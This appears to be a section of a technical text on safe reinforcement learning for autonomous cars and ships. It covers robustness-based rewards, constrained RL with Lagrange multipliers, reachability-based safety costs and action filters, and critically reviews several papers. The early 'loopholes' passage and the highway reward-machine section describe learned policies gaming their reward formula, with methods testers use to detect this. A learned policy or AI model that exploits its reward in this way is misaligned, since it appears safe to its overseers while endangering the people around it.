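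### Caution, loopholes and wrong measurements

An uncapped distance margin can make a policy too cautious because it rewards the car for keeping more distance than it needs. In busy traffic, other drivers move into the space that the car leaves, and it drops back again. A tester can detect this by comparing successive saved versions of the policy. Mean speed or route completion falls, while the satisfaction rate stays near 100% and average robustness rises. If capping the margin doesn't restore progress, the weight on violations may be too high. A policy that loses far more for a small violation than it gains by merging may never merge.

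A policy that exploits the formula is harder to notice because its score looks good. In the earlier same-lane example, where a small sideways overlap hid a large shortfall in distance, steering 0.2 metres sideways improves the score more easily than braking. The typical sign is that the satisfaction rate rises while a measurement outside the formula, such as the smallest gap to any vehicle, gets worse. Another is that the rule applies for a shrinking share of the time during training. Testers should also watch the highest-scoring drives, since those that successfully exploit a loophole will be among them. A policy can also raise its score by breaking rules that nobody formalized.

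Errors in sensed distances can make the monitor miss a violation. If a sensor reads 2 metres too far, a true margin of −1 becomes +1 and the monitor records the rule as satisfied. When the training reward also uses sensed distances, a policy can learn to steer the car into positions where sensor errors raise the reward, for instance where the car ahead drops out of view. The tester should therefore score every drive twice, once from the car's own measurements and once from the simulator's true positions or an independent reference on a test track. If the first score is positive and the second is negative, sensor error has hidden a violation.

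The designer can allow for known errors by setting the required robustness score above zero. In the stopping-distance example with the lead car at 25 metres per second, an error of 1 metre in the gap and 1 metre per second in the lead car's speed can together lower the margin by about 4.1 metres. Requiring a score of at least 4.1 allows for both errors, but not for a vehicle that the sensor misses.

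### A limit with a learned multiplier

With a fixed penalty, the designer chooses how much progress is worth one violation and finds out after training how many violations result. A *constrained Markov decision process* separates the reward from a safety cost and lets the designer set a limit, d, on the expected cost. The goal is then to find the policy with the highest expected reward within that limit.

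The usual way to solve this is *Lagrangian relaxation*. The program trains the policy on

reward − λ × cost

where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. It raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost falls below. If λ is 4, the policy causes 0.20 violations per drive against a limit of 0.05, and the step size is 10, the next λ is 4 + 10 × 0.15 = 5.5. The multiplier is thus a penalty weight that training adjusts automatically.

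Ikemoto and Ushio, whose exponential reward with yes-or-no verdicts appeared earlier, apply this method to STL formulas. The formula supplies the constraint, and the rest of the task stays in the ordinary reward. Because the verdicts don't measure the size of a violation, the multiplier responds only to how often the inner formula fails.

Constrained reinforcement learning limits the average cost, so it can't rule out a violation in any particular drive. The policy can also exceed the limit while training is still adjusting λ, the penalty weight on that cost. If the cost comes from a robustness formula, the constraint has the same loopholes and measurement errors as the formula.

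### A safety cost that looks ahead

A momentary margin can be positive even when a crash is already unavoidable. A car travelling at 15 metres per second on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3 can brake at about 2.9 m/s², so it needs about 38 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead and there is no room to steer around it, the car will hit it, but a margin defined as the distance to the obstacle is still +30.

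Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, use a value that takes the future into account. They start with a momentary score h that combines two requirements: the car must not overlap the obstacle or exceed the limits of stable steering. They scale the score for each requirement and join the two with log-sum-exp. The resulting h resembles a smoothed robustness score with its sign reversed, so negative means safe.

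*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* then asks how bad h will get if the controller chooses the best actions from now on and disturbances are as harmful as possible. Leaving out disturbances, the value V of a state is

V(now) = the larger of h(now) and the lowest V among the states that the car can reach next

Suppose h is −5 now. Holding course leads to a state with V = +1, and steering at once leads to one with V = −3. The present value is the larger of −5 and −3, which is −3, so the car can still avoid a crash. If it holds course, it may reach a state where every action leads to contact, so V is +1, but h is −2 and the state would still be classed as safe by the momentary score. The stopping-distance margin also accounts for future motion, but only for braking and with a formula derived by hand.

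Computing V on a grid is too slow with six quantities describing the car and obstacle, so Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate V. Five professional drivers did more than 300 avoidance tests in a passenger car. Mirroring and shifting the recordings helped produce about 4.4 million data points.

Two simplifications weaken the theoretical guarantee. The theory assumes the worst disturbance, but the training formula uses the recorded next state. Training also applies a discount of 0.99, which lets present safety offset later danger. If h stays at −1 for ten steps before an unavoidable violation of 0.1, the discounted value at the first of those steps is about −0.005, which counts as safe.

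The safety cost is 0 wherever the learned V is negative or zero, and rises to 1 as V grows. A variant of soft actor-critic maximises the driving reward subject to an expected discounted cost of at most 1. A PID controller adjusts the multiplier using the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and the recent rise in cost, whereas the standard method uses only the accumulated excess. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy could spend the first 20 steps of one drive in twenty at the maximum cost and stay within the limit, with an expected cost of 0.91.

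In simulation, the car had to steer around a stationary obstacle on a slippery road and return to its lane. Jiang and colleagues trained each version with ten random seeds.

| Safety cost | Multiplier update | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned reachability value | PID | 100% | 100% |
| momentary score | PID | 100% | 70% |
| learned reachability value | standard | 100% | 90% |

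The reachability value therefore improved task completion but not the collision rate. If each seed contributed one run, as the round percentages suggest, the methods had ten successes and seven. An exact test gives about a 21% probability of a difference at least that large between equally good methods. The momentary cost was also a weak baseline. It stays at zero until the car touches the obstacle or becomes unstable, so it provides no earlier signal of a collision than a collision penalty does. A fairer test would include a simple cost that rises as the car approaches the obstacle.

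Jiang and colleagues also ran the policy on a real car at about 15 metres per second, with electronic stability control switched off, and compared it with a conventional planner. Both avoided the obstacle. The learned policy had a peak yaw rate of 15.5 degrees per second, against 32.1 for the planner, and its largest steering angle was less than half the planner's. The published comparison covers a single case, so it doesn't show how often either controller would succeed.

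The learned safety boundary applies to a stationary obstacle and to cars and roads like those in the recordings. Jiang and colleagues leave moving obstacles, changing friction and imperfect state estimates to future work. The experiment also can't show whether the constraint would make a car drive too slowly, because the policy only steers and a separate controller is set to hold the speed constant.

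### Restricting the actions

An *action filter* checks actions before the vehicle carries them out. It can replace an unsafe action, change it to a nearby safe one, or remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses (action masking). Unlike a multiplier, it acts at every step, including during training.

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, apply action masking to a simulated container ship. They express the international collision regulations for ships, the COLREGS, in temporal logic and prove that a small state machine follows the formalized rules. The state machine determines which actions the policy may choose:

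| Situation | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| no collision course | any combination of seven accelerations and seven turning rates |
| the other ship must give way | hold course and speed |
| the policy's ship must give way | turns that begin a verified avoidance manoeuvre |
| emergency | the action of a separate emergency controller |

To verify a manoeuvre, the program simulates a turn of at least 20 degrees in the required direction. It predicts that the other ship will hold its course and speed, and enlarges that ship's outline for safety. It then searches for a continuation of up to 200 seconds that avoids contact and ends with the ships no longer on a collision course. An emergency begins if any movement within assumed limits on speed and acceleration could bring the other ship to the path of the policy's ship in 180 seconds or less.

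Krasowski and Althoff trained ten policies of each type on random encounters and tested them on 600 other random encounters and 49 critical encounters from recorded traffic off the US coast. The unrestricted policies received a penalty for collisions, and a second group also received a hand-designed reward for following the rules.

| Training | Filter in the test | Goal reached, random encounters | Collisions, random encounters | Rule violations per episode, random encounters | Goal reached, recorded traffic |
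|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrestricted | no | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% |
| with rule reward | no | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% |
| unrestricted | yes | 44.0% | 0 | 0 | 78.3% |
| with rule reward | yes | 47.6% | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| with filter | yes | 86.3% | 0 | 0 | 78.2% |

In these tests, the rule reward hardly improved compliance, while the filter eliminated violations and collisions. The rule reward was not a robustness score. A robustness reward might have done better, but it too would have allowed the policy to choose a forbidden action.

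On the random encounters, policies trained with the filter reached the goal only half a percentage point less often than the unrestricted policies, and 4.4 points less often than those trained on the rule reward. Their episodes lasted 647 seconds on average, compared with 566 for the unrestricted policies and 544 for those trained on the rule reward. Adding the filter only after training roughly halved the share of goals reached. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the filter forces these policies into situations they rarely met in training. On recorded traffic, which was less demanding, the policies trained with the filter had no advantage over those that received it later.

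The guarantee covers two ships on the open sea and assumes an exact model of the policy's ship and no measurement errors. With three or more ships, the COLREGS can require a ship to turn for one neighbour and hold course for another, and they don't specify how to resolve the conflict. In the random tests, the other ship kept an almost constant course and speed, close to what the manoeuvre check predicts, so those results provide little evidence of how the policy would handle a ship that moves erratically.

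The proof doesn't cover the emergency manoeuvres either. The regulations require a ship to minimise risk but don't define how, so Krasowski and Althoff could not verify that part. They observed no collisions in testing but did not prove that none can occur. The printed formula for ending an emergency also contains an error. According to the text, the ships must be more than a minimum distance apart, but the inequality requires them to be within it. A proof about the intended rule would not apply to a program that used the formula as printed.

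### Filters in highway traffic

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward machine with an action filter for highway traffic, where any nearby car may change lanes. Both use yes-or-no checks of whether the car is a safe distance from the vehicles in front and behind, in its own lane and in the next one. The reward machine has four states, for safe and unsafe lane keeping and for safe and unsafe lane changing. The reward is 0 in the unsafe states and the car's speed divided by a target speed in the safe states.

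The target speed creates a loophole that can reward a car for staying where it can't change lanes. The target is normally 10 metres per second, but it drops to the lead car's speed if that car is near and any of the four distance checks fails, presumably to avoid penalising a car that can't overtake. As a result, a car that follows safely at 5 metres per second earns 0.5 per step when the next lane is free and 1 when a vehicle there is too close. Collision rates and average speeds wouldn't reveal this behaviour, so a tester would have to measure how often the car drives with a neighbour inside the safe distance.

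The filter looks up the results of the four checks in a table of permitted actions. If the first network chooses a forbidden action, the program switches to another network trained without that action. There are up to 11 networks in total. The table always permits at least one action, even if none is safe. For example, when the vehicles in front and behind are both too close and a lane change is blocked, the car must hold its speed.

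Yan and colleagues tested the method in CARLA at up to 10 metres per second, which is slow for a highway. The table shows the share of test episodes without a collision. The last column is for tests in which vehicles in the next lane sometimes cut in suddenly.

| Method | Two lanes | Merging | Exiting | Two lanes, sudden cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary Q-learning network | 8.6% | 97.3% | 62.1% | 5.0% |
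| learned multiplier | 96.9% | 57.1% | 40.0% | 37.9% |
| filter with one network | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 38.0% |
| the same with adapted lane rules | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 87.5% |
| full method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% |

The multiplier helped greatly on two lanes but did worse than the ordinary network in merging and exiting. The filters prevented nearly all collisions in normal traffic but reduced progress by an amount that depended on their design. The car took its exit in 80.2% of episodes with the full method, compared with 42.3% with the simple filter and 50.2% with the version with adapted lane rules.

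One of those lane rules counts a vehicle near the lane boundary as being in both lanes. This probably explains much of the improvement with sudden cut-ins, because the filter can react before the other vehicle has finished moving over. In Yan and colleagues' cut-in test, safety depended more on which vehicles the filter checked than on the reward. Removing the adapted rules from the full method lowered the collision-free rate from 92.9% to 37.7%, while removing the reward machine lowered it only to 87.1%.

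The safe-distance rule assumes known braking limits and a reaction time, and the program reads the exact positions and speeds of all vehicles from the simulator. The rule accounts for how hard a neighbour might brake, but not for a sudden swerve into the car's lane. On a road with more than two lanes, the full method had no collisions in normal traffic but crashed in 13.4% of episodes with sudden cut-ins, although its average speed fell from 7.34 to 6.69 metres per second. The paper's conclusion that the method is collision-free in training and deployment therefore holds only for ordinary traffic. Even the training result is unclear, because the paper defines its measure once as the share of collision-free episodes and once as the number of collisions.
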